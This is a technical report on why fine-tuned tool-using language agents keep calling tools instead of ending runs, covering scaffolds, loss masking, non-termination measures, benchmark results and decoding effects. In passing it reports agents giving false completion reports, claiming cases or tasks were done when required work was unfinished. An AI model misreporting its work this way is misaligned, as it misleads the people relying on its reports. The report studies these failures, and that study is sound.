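# Why fine-tuned tool-using language agents fail to stop

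## How a tool-using agent runs, ends and is fine-tuned

A language agent is a language model that a program runs in a loop so that the model can use tools. The model only produces text. When that text contains a request to search files, open a web page or run a command, the surrounding program, which developers often call the scaffold, carries out the request, adds the result to the model's input, and runs the model again. People use such agents to repair software, answer questions from the web and query databases. Many developers start from a general-purpose model and train it further on records of past runs, which is called supervised fine-tuning (SFT).

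Some agents trained this way keep calling tools, sometimes long after the answer has appeared in the text they have read, until a limit in the scaffold ends the run. To explain this failure, we need to know what normally ends a run and what the training teaches.

### One run, turn by turn

In a hypothetical example, a user asks an agent how long a program waits for a server to reply before giving up. The agent has two tools, a text search over the program's files and a file viewer.

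The scaffold gives the model its instructions, a description of the two tools, and the question. In its first turn (a turn is one complete output of the model), the model writes a line of reasoning and a call that searches for the word "timeout". The scaffold runs the search and appends the observation (the text a tool returns), which has three matching lines, one of which points to a settings file. The model reads everything so far, including the observation, and writes a second turn that calls the file viewer on the settings file. The second observation is the content of that file, including a line that sets the timeout to 30 seconds. In its third turn, the model writes that the program waits 30 seconds and names the file. Because this turn contains no tool call, the scaffold passes the answer to the user and ends the run.

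A trajectory is the full record of a run, from question to answer. *ACC* (Su, Fang and colleagues, 2026) represents it as *k* − 1 turns that each contain reasoning, an action and an observation, followed by a last turn that contains reasoning and the answer. In the timeout example, *k* is 3. Real runs are often much longer. *How the agent loop works*, Anthropic's guide for developers who build on its agent software, mentions complex tasks that chain dozens of tool calls. In *JET* (Choi, Han and Lee, 2026), agents answering questions about code repositories made more than ten tool calls per question on average.

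In the basic loop, only the text carries over from one turn to the next. At each turn, the model rereads all of it and produces either another tool call or an answer. The model has no stored plan for when to finish unless it has written one into the text.

### How a run ends

The timeout run ended in the most common way, with a turn that contains no tool call. In Anthropic's software, the loop continues until the model responds without a tool call, and that response becomes the result. OpenAI's *Running agents* describes much the same loop, which runs again after each tool call and ends when the model returns a final output.

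Other scaffolds require an explicit signal. In the one that Choi and colleagues used, the model has to write its final answer inside a specially marked "finish" block, and the scaffold ends the run when that block appears. The signal can also be a tool call. Strands Agents' *strands.experimental.tools.stop.stop* documents a tool whose only function is to end the loop. When the model calls it, the tool sets a flag, the loop checks the flag after the current batch of tools has run, and the model doesn't run again. In the Python version, the model's last message is then a tool call, with no answer turn after it. So stopping can't be defined as a turn without a tool call, because only some scaffolds use that convention.

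A run can also end at a step limit, a maximum number of turns or tool calls that the developer sets. When a run hits the limit, OpenAI's software raises an error. Anthropic's returns a result marked as an error, and it has no limit unless the developer sets one. The scaffold of Choi and colleagues forces the model to write an answer and then ends the run. This is convenient for scoring, but it produces trajectories that end in an answer although the model never chose to stop. Anyone who looks only at the final turn could mistake such a run for one that ended normally.

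### Ending a turn is different from ending the run

Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words that average three or four characters in English. They also use control tokens, which mark structure and are normally hidden from the user. Qwen's *Key Concepts*, the introductory documentation for Alibaba's Qwen models, describes a control token that follows every turn. In Qwen's format for tool use, the same token ends a turn that calls a tool, the message that contains the tool's result, and the final answer.

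When the model produces the end-of-turn token, generation halts and the scaffold checks the output for a tool call. If there is one, the scaffold runs the tool and the loop repeats. The token by itself shows only that the model has finished writing for the moment, not whether the task is done.

To produce each turn, the model computes a probability for every possible next token, the software picks one, and these steps repeat until the turn is complete. The run ends if the turn is an answer and continues if it is a tool call. This report uses "stop decision" as shorthand for ending the run at a given turn instead of calling another tool.

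In the timeout example, the model chose three times whether to continue or stop. It could have guessed a number immediately or after the search, and it could have opened more files after the settings file. It continued twice and stopped once, so its turns contain three end-of-turn tokens but only one decision to stop. A run with twenty tool calls, one per turn, contains twenty-one end-of-turn tokens from the model and also only one decision to stop. A run that the step limit cut off may contain no decision to stop.

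Ending a turn and ending a run are easy to confuse, partly because of the vocabulary. OpenAI's guide to the text format of its open gpt-oss models uses "stop token" for any token that should halt generation, including the one that follows a tool call. But the two can fail separately. NVIDIA's training tutorial *Multi-Turn Agent (Tool-Calling) SFT with NeMo AutoModel* shows a small Qwen model, before fine-tuning, that should have used a tool to look up a share price. Instead, the model failed to end its turn: it answered in prose, invented a web page and repeated it until it reached its limit of 256 tokens. By contrast, an agent can make thirty well-formed tool calls, correctly produce the end-of-turn token after each one, and still fail to end the run before it hits the step limit.

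Some formats, such as gpt-oss, use one token to close a tool call and another to close a finished response. Meta's *Llama 3.1* documentation describes a similar split, with an end-of-message token when the model expects a tool result and an end-of-turn token when it has finished. This split depends on a line in the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to the model. Without it, calls to the developer's own tools also close with the end-of-turn token.

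Even when calls and answers end with separate tokens, the closing token comes too late to be where the model decides to stop. In the gpt-oss format, the model names the tool in a header before it writes the content of the call, so the turn is already identifiable as a call or an answer before the closing token. The decision has to come earlier, in the text that determines which of the two the turn becomes. If the model reasons before it acts, that text may be a sentence in which it notes that the settings file has resolved the question. If it doesn't, the text may be a single token, the first word of the answer in place of the marker that opens a tool call. Choi and colleagues place the decision in the part of the last turn's text that precedes the finish block.

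### What supervised fine-tuning teaches

SFT trains the model to predict recorded trajectories token by token. Often a stronger model produced these trajectories. For example, one of the training sets that Choi and colleagues used consists of 1,000 trajectories by Claude Sonnet 4.5. No tools run during this training because the trajectories already contain the observations. The model reads a trajectory up to some point and assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the training procedure compares these probabilities with the actual next token.

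The measure of error is cross-entropy. Hugging Face's *SFT Trainer*, the documentation of a training tool for language models, gives it as

$$
\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t})
$$

Here $y_t$ is the token at position $t$, $y_{<t}$ is everything before it, $T$ is the length of the record, and $p_\theta$ is the probability that a model with parameters $\theta$ assigns to the recorded token. A token adds about 0.11 to the loss if the model assigned it a probability of 0.9, about 2.3 if the probability was 0.1, and about 4.6 if it was 0.01. Training adjusts the parameters to lower the total loss, which makes the recorded tokens more probable in the contexts where they occurred.

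For an agent this formula covers too much. A trajectory contains the user's question and the text of every observation, and the agent will never have to write either. The usual practice is to leave them out with a loss mask, a list of ones and zeros with one entry for each token. With $m_t = 1$ for a token that counts and $m_t = 0$ for one that doesn't, the loss becomes

$$
\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\frac{\sum_{t} m_t \log p_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t})}{\sum_{t} m_t}
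$$

The denominator is the number of tokens included in the loss, which makes the loss a per-token average. *WebDancer* (2025), which trains agents to search the web, uses a loss of this form and masks the observations.

The table shows the timeout run under this mask. The token counts are invented, like the run itself.

| Part of the trajectory | Source | Tokens | In the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
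| Instructions, tool descriptions, question | Developer and user | 220 | Masked |
| Reasoning and search call | Model | 40 | Learned |
| End-of-turn token | Model | 1 | Learned |
| Search results | Tool | 90 | Masked |
| Reasoning and call to open the settings file | Model | 35 | Learned |
| End-of-turn token | Model | 1 | Learned |
| Content of the settings file | Tool | 310 | Masked |
| Reasoning that the file resolves the question (stop decision) | Model | 12 | Learned |
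| Answer | Model | 20 | Learned |
| End-of-turn token | Model | 1 | Learned |

The model learns from 110 of the 730 tokens, or about 15 per cent. NVIDIA gives the actual count for one sample from a public tool-calling dataset, where 127 of 502 tokens, about a quarter, count toward the loss. In Qwen's format, the question and the observations also end with the end-of-turn token, but the mask excludes those copies from the loss along with the text around them.

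The model can still read masked text. *TriPhysBench* (2026), which trains agents on physics problems, distinguishes the loss mask from the attention mask, which controls which earlier tokens the model can read. In the timeout run, the model reads the content of the settings file when it predicts the answer, but it isn't trained to write settings files. Su and colleagues add that an observation influences training indirectly through the learned tokens that follow it, mostly through the next action.

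*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to training with reinforcement learning (which scores a model's own runs), argues that a model should learn only from tokens it chose, because anything else reinforces text that came from the environment. *WebDancer* cites earlier findings that masking observations generally improves performance and robustness. But masking is a convention, and *Don't Mask the Environment* (2026) proposes training on the observations too, arguing that it is useful to learn to predict what a tool returns even if the deployed agent never has to write it. Defaults also vary. NVIDIA's tutorial applies the mask by default, while Hugging Face requires developers who train on conversations to switch on a setting that restricts the loss to the model's own messages.

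Developers also differ in how they average the loss. *TriPhysBench* averages it over the learned tokens in each trajectory and then across trajectories, so a run with 1,100 learned tokens has the same weight as one with 110, and each token in the longer run has a tenth of the weight. *JoyInside-VLM-Agent* (2026) sums the loss over each trajectory's learned tokens without dividing by their number, so the longer run counts roughly ten times as much.

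None of this changes the weighting within a single trajectory, where every learned token has the same weight. *JoyInside-VLM-Agent* states that tags and brackets carry no separate weight, and the same is true of the words that determine whether the run is over. In the timeout run, each of the twelve tokens in the stop decision has a weight of 1/110 in the loss, the same as a quotation mark in the search call. Changing these weights, or also masking some of the model's own turns, departs from standard SFT.

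## What counts as failing to stop, and how it is measured

A count of runs that hit the turn limit doesn't distinguish agents that fail to stop from agents that need more turns. Suppose the agent in the timeout example reaches a limit of ten turns, so the log contains ten tool calls and no final answer. The agent may have read the line with the 30-second timeout after its second turn and kept opening files anyway. Or the program may have been much larger, with that line in the fortieth file, and the agent ran out of turns before reaching it.

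A run is *non-terminating* if a limit outside the model (on turns, tool calls, time or total text) ended it before the model chose to. Anyone with a complete log can check this. A non-terminating run is also a *failure to stop* if stopping would have been the better choice at some earlier turn, either because the model had already read enough to answer or because none of its tools could help and it should have reported that. The log alone isn't enough to establish this, because someone has to judge what information the model had at each turn, and people can disagree about that.

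### Runs near the boundary

In its third turn, an agent writes that the program waits 30 seconds, then repeats that sentence until it reaches the length limit for one turn. The model decided to answer but failed to end the turn, so this does not count as non-termination. If the repetition starts earlier, during the reasoning, the model has not yet chosen what to do, but it has still hit a limit on the turn rather than on the run. This fault can easily go unnoticed in statistics, because a scaffold that treats any turn without a tool call as the final answer will accept the repeated text and end the run normally.

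Looping is also distinct from failing to stop. An agent that opens the settings file six times in a row and then answers has looped but terminated, while one that opens ten different files and reaches the limit is non-terminating even though it never looped. The two often occur together because each repetition becomes part of the text that the model reads next.

If the agent finds the line, opens six more files to be sure, and answers in turn nine, a limit of ten turns makes this over-exploration that ends in an answer. The same behaviour counts as non-termination under a limit of eight, because the run is cut off before the agent answers. A non-termination rate therefore means little without the limit used, and limits vary a lot. *PAST-Bench* (2026) ran one model, MiniMax-M2.7, inside several agent programs. Most of these programs limited iterations to between 30 and 100, and their time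 limits ranged from 300 to 1,200 seconds.

A turn can also contain both the answer and another tool call. For example, the model may write that the program waits 30 seconds and, in the same turn, open another file to double-check. A scaffold that ends only on a turn without a tool call will run the call and continue. If the agent does this in every turn from the third to the tenth, the correct answer appears in the log eight times, but the run is still non-terminating because no turn ended it, and it is a clear failure to stop.

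The run of the agent with the fortieth file is non-terminating, but the agent did nothing wrong by continuing. One way to check is to raise the limit. If the agent then finds the line and answers, the old limit was too low. This check doesn't work for a question that the files can't answer, because an agent that never gives up will use up any limit.

*Diagnosing with Insights* (Bi, Gao and colleagues, 2026) names several of these failures separately. A "termination miss" is a run in which the agent continues after it has completed the task. "Premature termination" is stopping before the task is complete, and a "step loop" is unjustified repetition of earlier steps. A termination miss isn't the same as non-termination. The nine-turn run is a termination miss even though it ended in an answer, and the run with the fortieth file isn't one even though it hit the limit. Bi and colleagues built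 their own dataset by inserting failures into successful runs, so it can't show how often any of these failures happens naturally.

### What the usual measures miss

The simplest measure is the share of runs that reach a limit. Most scaffolds have more than one limit, and it matters which one a run hit because a slow model can reach a time limit after very few actions. In *RestoreBench* (2026), agents repair power-grid simulations that no longer yield a solution. The benchmark labels runs that use up their ten permitted manoeuvres separately from runs that exceed 2,400 seconds.

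Time limits also hide whether an agent would have stopped by itself, so *Humanize MLE Agents* (2026) excludes stretches of work that ran out of time from its percentages. In the paper, agents alternate on machine-learning tasks, and a stretch ends when it reaches five accepted experiments, when the agent chooses to stop, or when the time for exploration runs out. Agents chose to end 655 of the 1,438 stretches that didn't run out of time, or 45.5 per cent. The share was 12.8 per cent for the first stretch on a task and 60.3 per cent for later ones. Of the 655 stretches, 248 produced no accepted experiment, so an agent's choice to stop isn't evidence that it got anything done.

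Some benchmarks can't detect a failure to stop in successful runs. *RestoreBench* ends the run as soon as a manoeuvre solves the problem, so an agent that would have kept adjusting the grid gets the same label as one that would have stopped.

A second common measure is the share of runs with no valid answer, which depends heavily on the scaffold. If the scaffold forces an answer at the limit, as Choi and colleagues' does, this share falls toward zero however many runs hit the limit. Other scaffolds inflate the share by including unrelated failures. *PAST-Bench*, for example, gives a score of zero both to episodes that time out and to those that crash.

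The truncation rate is the share of outputs cut short by a length limit. Developers use the term both for single turns and for whole trajectories that exceed the model's context window, which are largely unrelated. For example, *BABA-Bench* (Vasudevan, Mehta and Sweeney, 2026) allowed 16,384 tokens per response and 150 actions per run. The token limit would cut off a turn that never ends, but an agent that used all 150 actions on short, well-formed tool calls would have a per-turn truncation rate of zero.

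The repeated-action rate, the share of calls that duplicate an earlier call, detects loops well, but it misses agents that wander without repeating a call and counts sensible retries as repetition. In *Beyond Function Calling*, Tian, Shi and colleagues (2026) gave twelve models tasks whose tools malfunctioned in ways the agents could work around, sometimes by retrying. After the first failed call, the models retried the same tool in 44 to 76 per cent of runs, and the most accurate model was among those that retried often.

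The closest measure of failure to stop is the number of calls an agent makes after a forced answer would have been as good as its final one. Researchers interrupt the run at successive points, make the model answer, and see when the answer stops improving (Choi and colleagues use a forced-answer procedure). This takes a lot of extra computation and requires a way to score answers, and a lucky guess can make an early answer look better supported than it was. It also doesn't show whether the agent eventually stopped by itself, so researchers also need to count the runs that hit the limit.

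The table applies these measures to the example runs, with a limit of ten turns and no forced answer at the limit.

| Run | Reaches the step limit | No final answer | Truncated turn | Repeated calls | Calls after enough information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats its answer until the turn's length limit | No | Depends on the scorer | Yes | 0 | 0 |
| Opens the settings file six times, then answers | No | No | No | 5 | 5 |
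| Opens six more files, then answers | No | No | No | 0 | 6 |
| States the answer in every turn but keeps calling tools | Yes | Yes | No | 0 | 8 |
| Hits the limit before it reaches the fortieth file | Yes | Yes | No | 0 | 0 |

Only the last column separates the bottom two runs.

### How often runs hit the limit

The highest share comes from very long tasks. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench*, tested 17 models on 46 jobs at a command line, such as reproducing a research result, with 90 minutes for each. They report 660 unresolved runs. In 518 of these (79 per cent), time ran out while the agent was still working. In 124 (19 per cent), the agent ended the run itself, and technical errors account for the rest. (With 17 models, 46 tasks and 50 successes, there should be 732 unresolved runs, so these shares may not cover all of them.)

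Most of the 518 were probably not failures to stop, because the agents still had a lot left to do. Li and colleagues scored partial progress from 0 to 1, and timed-out runs averaged between 0.10 and 0.35, depending on the model. Some of the time may have gone on over-exploration, and Li and colleagues expect gains from less redundant exploration and fewer repeated checks. But that time would have been wasted before the agents had a finished result, and failing to stop means continuing after having one.

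Vasudevan and colleagues found nearly the reverse. Their agents act for patients in 47 simulated cases, for instance by finding out which insurer pays for a walker and then ordering it. Fourteen models attempted each case three times, and 1,053 of the 1,974 runs didn't reach all the required outcomes. The agent ended 744 of those (71 per cent) by calling the "finish" tool with required work still open, while only 219 (21 per cent) reached the limit of 150 actions. In 97 per cent of the early finishes, the agent had performed at least one operation that was part of the work. Of 717 final reports that clearly claimed the case was complete, 233 were wrong.

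The time and action limits explain some of this contrast. Runs in Li and colleagues' study lasted an average of 88.9 of the 90 minutes allowed, so almost any agent was likely to run out of time. In *BABA-Bench*, the models averaged between 46 and 127 of the 150 actions allowed, and the prompt showed how many remained. Neither the 79 nor the 21 per cent figure applies to language agents in general.

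Differences between models on the same tasks are more informative. In *Mind2Act World* (2026), three models controlled simulated robots for up to 150 decisions per episode. In one setting, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash ran out of decisions in 160 of 450 episodes, GPT-6 Astra in 15, and Gemini-4-Argon in none. In *BABA-Bench*, Inkling, a model from Thinking Machines Lab, used all 150 actions in 54 per cent of its runs, while all 87 of Gemini 3.7 Flash's incomplete runs ended before the limit. However, agents that reach the limit may just make slower progress, and aren't necessarily bad at stopping.

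### Why a long run need not be a failure to stop

Tian and colleagues classify 48.6 per cent of failed runs with unreliable tools as "ineffective continuation" and 26.7 per cent as "early abandonment". A run can get either label without hitting a limit, so the 48.6 per cent is not a non-termination rate. An ineffective continuation is a failed run with heavy tool use after the first error. The thresholds for "heavy" are medians, which are three calls after the error and one call for each tool that the task specifies. A run that makes four calls after an error and then gives a wrong answer can qualify. Median thresholds will also put a large share of runs on the high side whatever the agents do.

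These agents mostly lacked a diagnosis of what was wrong with their tools. On a subset of 200 tasks, Tian and colleagues gave five models another ten rounds after a failure, and accuracy rose by 3.5 to 11.5 percentage points. When they instead gave the models this diagnosis, accuracy rose by 25.5 to 35.5 points. So few of these runs would have succeeded with more time, and they would not have succeeded by stopping earlier either, because the agents didn't have the answer yet.

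Agents can also stop early because they don't know how to proceed. In *PlanBench-XL*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested agents on retail questions that require a chain of lookups among 1,665 tools, with a limit of 100 turns. With some tools blocked, they told any agent about to finish with a wrong answer to keep exploring, up to five times per run. Most models gained less than 5 points. Vasudevan and colleagues gave two models a verified route through each case, and the share of runs that met every requirement rose from 29.8 to 91.5 per cent for one and from 44.0 to 97.2 per cent for the other. An agent that doesn't know how to proceed may give up or flounder until the limit, and in both cases a better stop decision would only change how it fails.

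### Finishing the task without reporting it

To isolate the stop decision, a study has to look at runs in which the agent finished the work. *Done, But Not Sure* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2026) does this with 20 models in simulated homes. In a typical task, the agent has to turn on a lamp and then end the episode by reporting success. It sees only what a camera on its body would show, and nothing tells it whether an action worked. One score measures whether the home ended up in the required state, and a second also requires a correct report.

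Two models had almost the same first score but very different second scores. Doubao-Seed-1.8 reached the required state in 40.4 per cent of 1,000 episodes and also reported correctly in 37.1 per cent. For InternVL3.5-38B, the figures were 39.9 and 17.4 per cent. In 201 of the 399 episodes where InternVL reached the required state, it used up its remaining steps, mostly by moving around, and never made a report. Gemini 3.1 Pro reached the required state far more often, but then ran out of steps without reporting in only 4 episodes.

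Counting every episode that runs out of steps can greatly overstate how often an agent finishes but fails to stop. In the same data, InternVL ran out of steps without a report in 66.1 per cent of all episodes, or about 661. It had achieved the goal in 201 of these but not in the other roughly 460. The 66.1 per cent is therefore more than three times the rate of failing to stop after finishing.

The 201 episodes are good evidence that an agent can finish a task and still not end the run, but weaker evidence about why. The agent may not have recognised that the lamp was on, and the step limits were short, between 5 and 40. Late reporting doesn't seem to be the main explanation, because when the ten models with detailed results reported correctly, they took on average no more than two steps after reaching the goal.

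Chen and colleagues also found models with the opposite problem. Claude Sonnet 4, for example, made a false report in 69.9 per cent of episodes. They then told the agents when an object was out of reach or a path was blocked. Claude's false reports fell by 23 percentage points, but its episodes with no report rose by 8.5 points, and correct completions rose by only 0.9. This is a reason to measure both errors together, since an intervention that reduces one can increase the other, and the success rate may hardly change.

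### Whether these figures bear on fine-tuning

These benchmarks test released models, nearly all of them general-purpose, without training them further. The models' developers had combined fine-tuning with other training, and the comparisons don't isolate the effect of fine-tuning. One of the models that Chen and colleagues tested, MiMo-Embodied-7B, had special training for tasks in physical environments. It ended 43.1 per cent of episodes without a report, about the same as the general model Qwen3-VL-32B at 44.6 per cent, but there was no version of it without the special training to compare it with, so the effect of that training is unknown. These studies establish that agents sometimes fail to stop, but not that SFT causes it.

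NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) covers models that the company fine-tuned itself. Even so, a non-termination rate for a finished model would be hard to interpret, because several stages of training could each change how readily it stops. Nemotron 3.5 Super went through two stages of SFT, then reinforcement learning, then further training to match several specialised teacher models.

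Comparing a model just before and just after SFT can be misleading, even with the same tasks, scaffold and limit. Before SFT, a model may answer in prose when it should call a tool, as the small Qwen model did in NVIDIA's tutorial. In many scaffolds, such a reply ends the run immediately, so the model would have a non-termination rate near zero because it never started the task. It is fairer to compare two fine-tuned versions of the same model that differ only in how training treated the decision to stop.

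## Why a rare stop decision is learned weakly

One explanation for agents that don't stop is that standard SFT gives every learned token equal weight. The tokens in which an agent decides to stop are a small part of a trajectory, so the decision gets a small part of the training signal, and the model learns it late or weakly. Choi and colleagues give the stop decision extra weight for this reason.

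The premises are sound, but the conclusion is less secure because "late or weakly" covers two effects. Stop decisions supply a small share of the training signal, which slows learning, but longer training can make up for that. Stops are also rare among the agent's decisions. If the model can't tell when it has enough information, this rarity determines the stop rate it learns, however long it trains.

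### How small the share is

Take an invented trajectory with 20 tool-call turns of 120 tokens each and a final turn of 400 tokens, 40 of which carry the decision to stop. The decision's share of the learned tokens is

$$
\frac{40}{20 \times 120 + 400} = \frac{40}{2800} \approx 1.4\%
$$

With 60 tool-call turns, the share falls to 40/7,600, or 0.5 per cent.

No one seems to have published a measurement of the stop decision's share of the loss, or of the gradient (the direction and size of the change that the loss implies), in a real fine-tuning run. Choi and colleagues call the share small but give no figure. The share of tokens is only a rough substitute, because some tokens are much harder to predict than others. In one trajectory that Li, Liang and colleagues examined in *Balancing Capability Acquisition and Retention in Offline Agent Fine-Tuning* (2026), the median turn had an average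 loss of about 0.41 per token, and a turn at the 90th percentile had about 0.80 (converted from the perplexities they report). The shares also change during training. As the model learns the syntax of tool calls, the loss on those tokens falls, and a badly predicted stop makes up more of the remaining loss.

We can also estimate how much a model gains by learning when to stop. Brown, Fu and Russell (2026), in *Settle*, split the loss on a token into a part for the choice to continue and a part for the choice of words. If $p$ is the probability of stopping and $r(z)$ is the probability of token $z$ given that the model continues, the loss on $z$ is

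$$
-\log(1-p) - \log r(z)
$$

Their work concerns the token that ends a model's reasoning before it answers, but the same split applies to the choice between a tool call and an answer. In the invented trajectory, each tool-call turn contributes one "continue" term, $-\log(1-p)$, and the final turn contributes one "stop" term, $-\log p$. The rest of the loss comes from wording, such as file names, search terms and the answer's text.

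A model that stops at random, with probability 1/21 at each turn, has a total loss of $\ln 21 + 20 \ln(21/20) \approx 4.0$ on these terms over the whole run. A model that assigns probability 1 to the correct decision at every turn has a loss of zero. A small Qwen model that Li, Liang and colleagues fine-tuned on 1,000 software-engineering runs had an average loss of 0.376 per token on new runs, or about 1,050 over 2,800 tokens. The difference of 4.0 between random and perfect timing is about 0.4 per cent of that total. This comparison is rough because it combines an invented run with a real average, but it suggests that a developer who picks the version of a model with the lowest loss could easily pick one that is bad at stopping.

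The split also shows that weighing the stop decision against the 2,760 other tokens is misleading. Only the 20 "continue" terms push the model away from stopping, and the tokens that spell out a search term don't.

The token count does affect how fast the model learns to stop. Brown and colleagues show that a stop example pushes up the model's raw score for stopping in proportion to $1-p$, and a continue example pushes it down in proportion to $p$. If the loss is averaged over the trajectory's tokens, the upward push is 2.7 times weaker in the run with 60 tool calls than in the one with 20. The delay in real training is harder to predict because AdamW, the optimiser that both Choi's and Brown's groups used, rescales each parameter's update by the recent size of its gradients. This compensates for a gradient that is small overall, but much less for one that is small relative to other gradients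 on the same parameters.

### What the model learns if it can't tell when it has enough

Now suppose that nothing in the text tells the model whether it has enough information. (This and the calculations that follow are illustrations, and they treat the decision as a single choice per turn, although a real decision is spread over several tokens.) All the model can learn is a constant stop rate $p$. With 20 continue decisions and one stop per trajectory, the loss on these decisions is

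$$
-\ln p - 20 \ln(1-p)
$$

which is lowest at $p = 1/21$, or 4.8 per cent. At that rate the upward push from the one stop exactly balances the downward pushes from the 20 tool calls, so further training doesn't change it.

If the software samples from the model's probabilities, the chance of 30 turns without a stop is $(20/21)^{30}$, or about 23 per cent. The same agent ends 22 per cent of its runs within the first five turns. Without a limit, its average run would last 21 turns, as long as the demonstrations. So an agent that is equally likely to stop at every turn can have the right average run length even though it often stops too early or hits the limit.

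*Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (Pipis, Garg et al., 2025) proves a related result for training data that contain an easy action with probability $p$ in every context, and otherwise whichever of $n$ hard actions is correct there. A learner that can't tell the contexts apart does best by giving the easy action probability $p$ and each hard action only $(1-p)/n$.

They also trained small models on walks through a graph with a central point and five branches, only one of which leads to the goal. At the centre, the training walks took the correct branch with probability 0.7 and returned to the start with probability 0.3. A model that can't identify the correct branch splits the 0.7 evenly across all five, giving each 0.14, so returning to the start, at 0.3, becomes the most likely single option. The trained models looped heavily when they mostly took the most likely option.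 They were large enough to represent the correct solution, but training didn't find it.

The same effect could make an agent even less likely to stop. In many formats, every tool call opens with the same marker, while answers can open with many different words. Suppose the demonstrations stop 60 per cent of the time in some situation, and the final answers open with ten equally common words. If the model can't predict which of these words comes next, it gives each a probability of 6 per cent and the tool-call marker 40 per cent. An agent that always takes the most likely token will then call a tool, even though stopping is more likely overall. A scaffold that requires a fixed marker for the final answer avoids this, unless the model writes free text first.

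Brown and colleagues tested whether Qwen3-4B, given partial solutions to mathematics problems, assigned a higher probability to ending its reasoning when its answer was already correct and would stay correct. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the model scored 0.53. After training on examples of good and bad stopping points, it scored about 0.83. The text evidently contained useful clues that the original model's stop probability hardly reflected. This is only indirect evidence about fine-tuned tool-using agents, because the model was a general release and called no tools.

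A model that has only partly learned when to stop can still fail to stop. Suppose it can distinguish the last six turns of the 21-turn demonstrations from earlier turns, but not from each other. One of the six is a stop, so its probability of stopping is zero on each of the first 15 turns and 1/6 on each turn after that. If the probability stays at 1/6 past turn 21, a sampled run reaches the 30-turn limit without stopping only 6.5 per cent of the time. But continuing is always more likely than stopping, so an agent that always takes the most likely option never stops.

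### How the choice of tokens affects stopping

Greedy decoding always takes the likeliest token. Developers often use it in evaluations because it makes results easier to reproduce. It raises the chance of hitting the limit from 23 per cent to 100 per cent for the agent with a constant stop rate of 1/21, because continuing is the likelier choice at every turn, with a probability of 95.2 per cent.

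Common settings between plain sampling and greedy decoding also suppress rare stops. A temperature below 1 exaggerates the differences between token probabilities, and a temperature of 0 is equivalent to greedy decoding. Nucleus sampling keeps only the most likely tokens, up to a combined probability such as 95 per cent. The table shows how each setting affects the agent with the constant stop rate, assuming that every tool call opens with the same token.

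| Decoding method | Chance of stopping at each turn | Runs that reach 30 turns |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 4.8% | 23% |
| Temperature 0.6 | 0.7% | 82% |
| Nucleus sampling at 95% | 0 | 100% |
| Greedy decoding | 0 | 100% |

Nucleus sampling at 95 per cent removes the option to stop entirely, because the probability of continuing already exceeds the threshold. Such settings are ordinary; Brown and colleagues used a temperature of 0.6 and a 95 per cent nucleus in their evaluations.

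This problem is older than tool-using agents. In *Consistency of a Recurrent Language Model With Respect to Incomplete Decoding*, Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2020) studied models that continue a text until they produce an end token. They call a decoding method incomplete if it excludes some tokens at each step, as greedy decoding and nucleus sampling do. They proved that a model can be certain to end its text under plain sampling and still never end it under an incomplete method. This happens if the end token always has some probability, but never enough for the method to include it.

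Models also failed to stop in practice, though less often than in the constructed case. With an older type of network, greedy decoding ran past 1,500 tokens on about 12 per cent of prompts, although the longest training text was less than a tenth of that length. Plain sampling never did. GPT-2, fine-tuned on Wikipedia text, ran past 500 tokens on 37.9 per cent of prompts under greedy decoding. When Welleck and colleagues modified GPT-2 so that its probability of ending could only rise with each token, the figure fell to zero, but the model became worse at predicting text. An agent with such a rule would also be sure to stop eventually, whether or not it had finished the task.

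Choi and colleagues tested their agents at temperature 0 with a limit of 30 steps. An 8-billion-parameter Qwen agent with standard SFT hit the limit on 86 of 260 questions. With a constant stop probability of 1/21, greedy decoding would always choose to continue, and the agent would have hit the limit on all 260. The agent had therefore learned at least something about when to stop. Greedy decoding probably contributed to the 86 cases, but the study did not compare it with sampling, so we can't tell how much.

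Raising the sampling temperature reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it. Pipis and colleagues found that looping largely disappeared at higher temperatures, but small models trained on a larger model's output still wrote much longer responses than the larger model did. If an agent hasn't learned to stop once it has enough information, sampling at a higher temperature ends more of its runs, but at arbitrary points.

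### Which weights change the stop rate

There is a serious objection to the token-share argument. With enough data and a large enough model, the amount of weight a context gets makes no difference to what the model finally learns there. Suppose that a fraction $q$ of the demonstrations that reach some context stop at that point, and that every example in this context has weight $w$. The average loss is

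$$
-w\,[\,q \ln p + (1-q)\ln(1-p)\,]
$$

This loss is lowest at $p = q$ for any positive $w$. A low weight delays learning, but the model still ends up with the stop rate in the demonstrations. So a small token share can't by itself explain why a fully trained model fails to stop.

However, fine-tuned agents may be far from fully trained in this sense. Choi and colleagues used 1,000 expert trajectories, in batches of 16, for up to four passes through the data. This gives at most about 250 updates and only 1,000 distinct examples of stopping. When training is this short and all contexts share the same parameters, the model may well fit the more heavily weighted contexts better. The graph experiment also shows that a large enough model can settle on average frequencies even when a better solution exists.

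A halting weight works differently, because it depends on what the demonstration did and not just on the context. If stop examples have weight $\lambda$ and continue examples have weight 1, the average loss becomes

$$
-\lambda q \ln p - (1-q)\ln(1-p)
$$

and the best stop rate moves from $q$ to

$$
p' = \frac{\lambda q}{\lambda q + 1 - q}
$$

In terms of log-odds (the logarithm of the probability of stopping divided by the probability of continuing), this is

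$$
\ln\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \ln\frac{q}{1-q} + \ln\lambda
$$

Giving stop examples a weight of 5 adds about 1.6 to the log-odds of stopping, the same as including each example five times. This can speed up learning, but it also trains the model to stop more often than the demonstrations do.

| Stop rate in the demonstrations | With λ = 5 | With λ = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4.8% (1/21) | 20% | 50% |
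| 30% | 68% | 90% |
| 90% | 98% | 99% |

The change is large where the demonstrations sometimes stop and sometimes continue, and zero where they never stop. As $\lambda$ grows without limit, the stop rate approaches 1 wherever the demonstrations ever stop. Masking the tool-call turns has the same effect.

If an agent can't tell early turns from late ones, the weight $\lambda$ only replaces stopping too late with stopping too early. At a stop rate of 20 per cent, sampled runs almost never reach 30 turns, but 67 per cent of them end within the first five. Under greedy decoding, the weight has no effect until it exceeds 20, and then the agent answers in its first turn without calling any tool. The weight is more useful if the agent can already distinguish early turns from late ones. With a stop rate of zero for the first 15 turns and 1/6 afterwards, any weight above 5 makes a greedy agent stop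 at turn 16.

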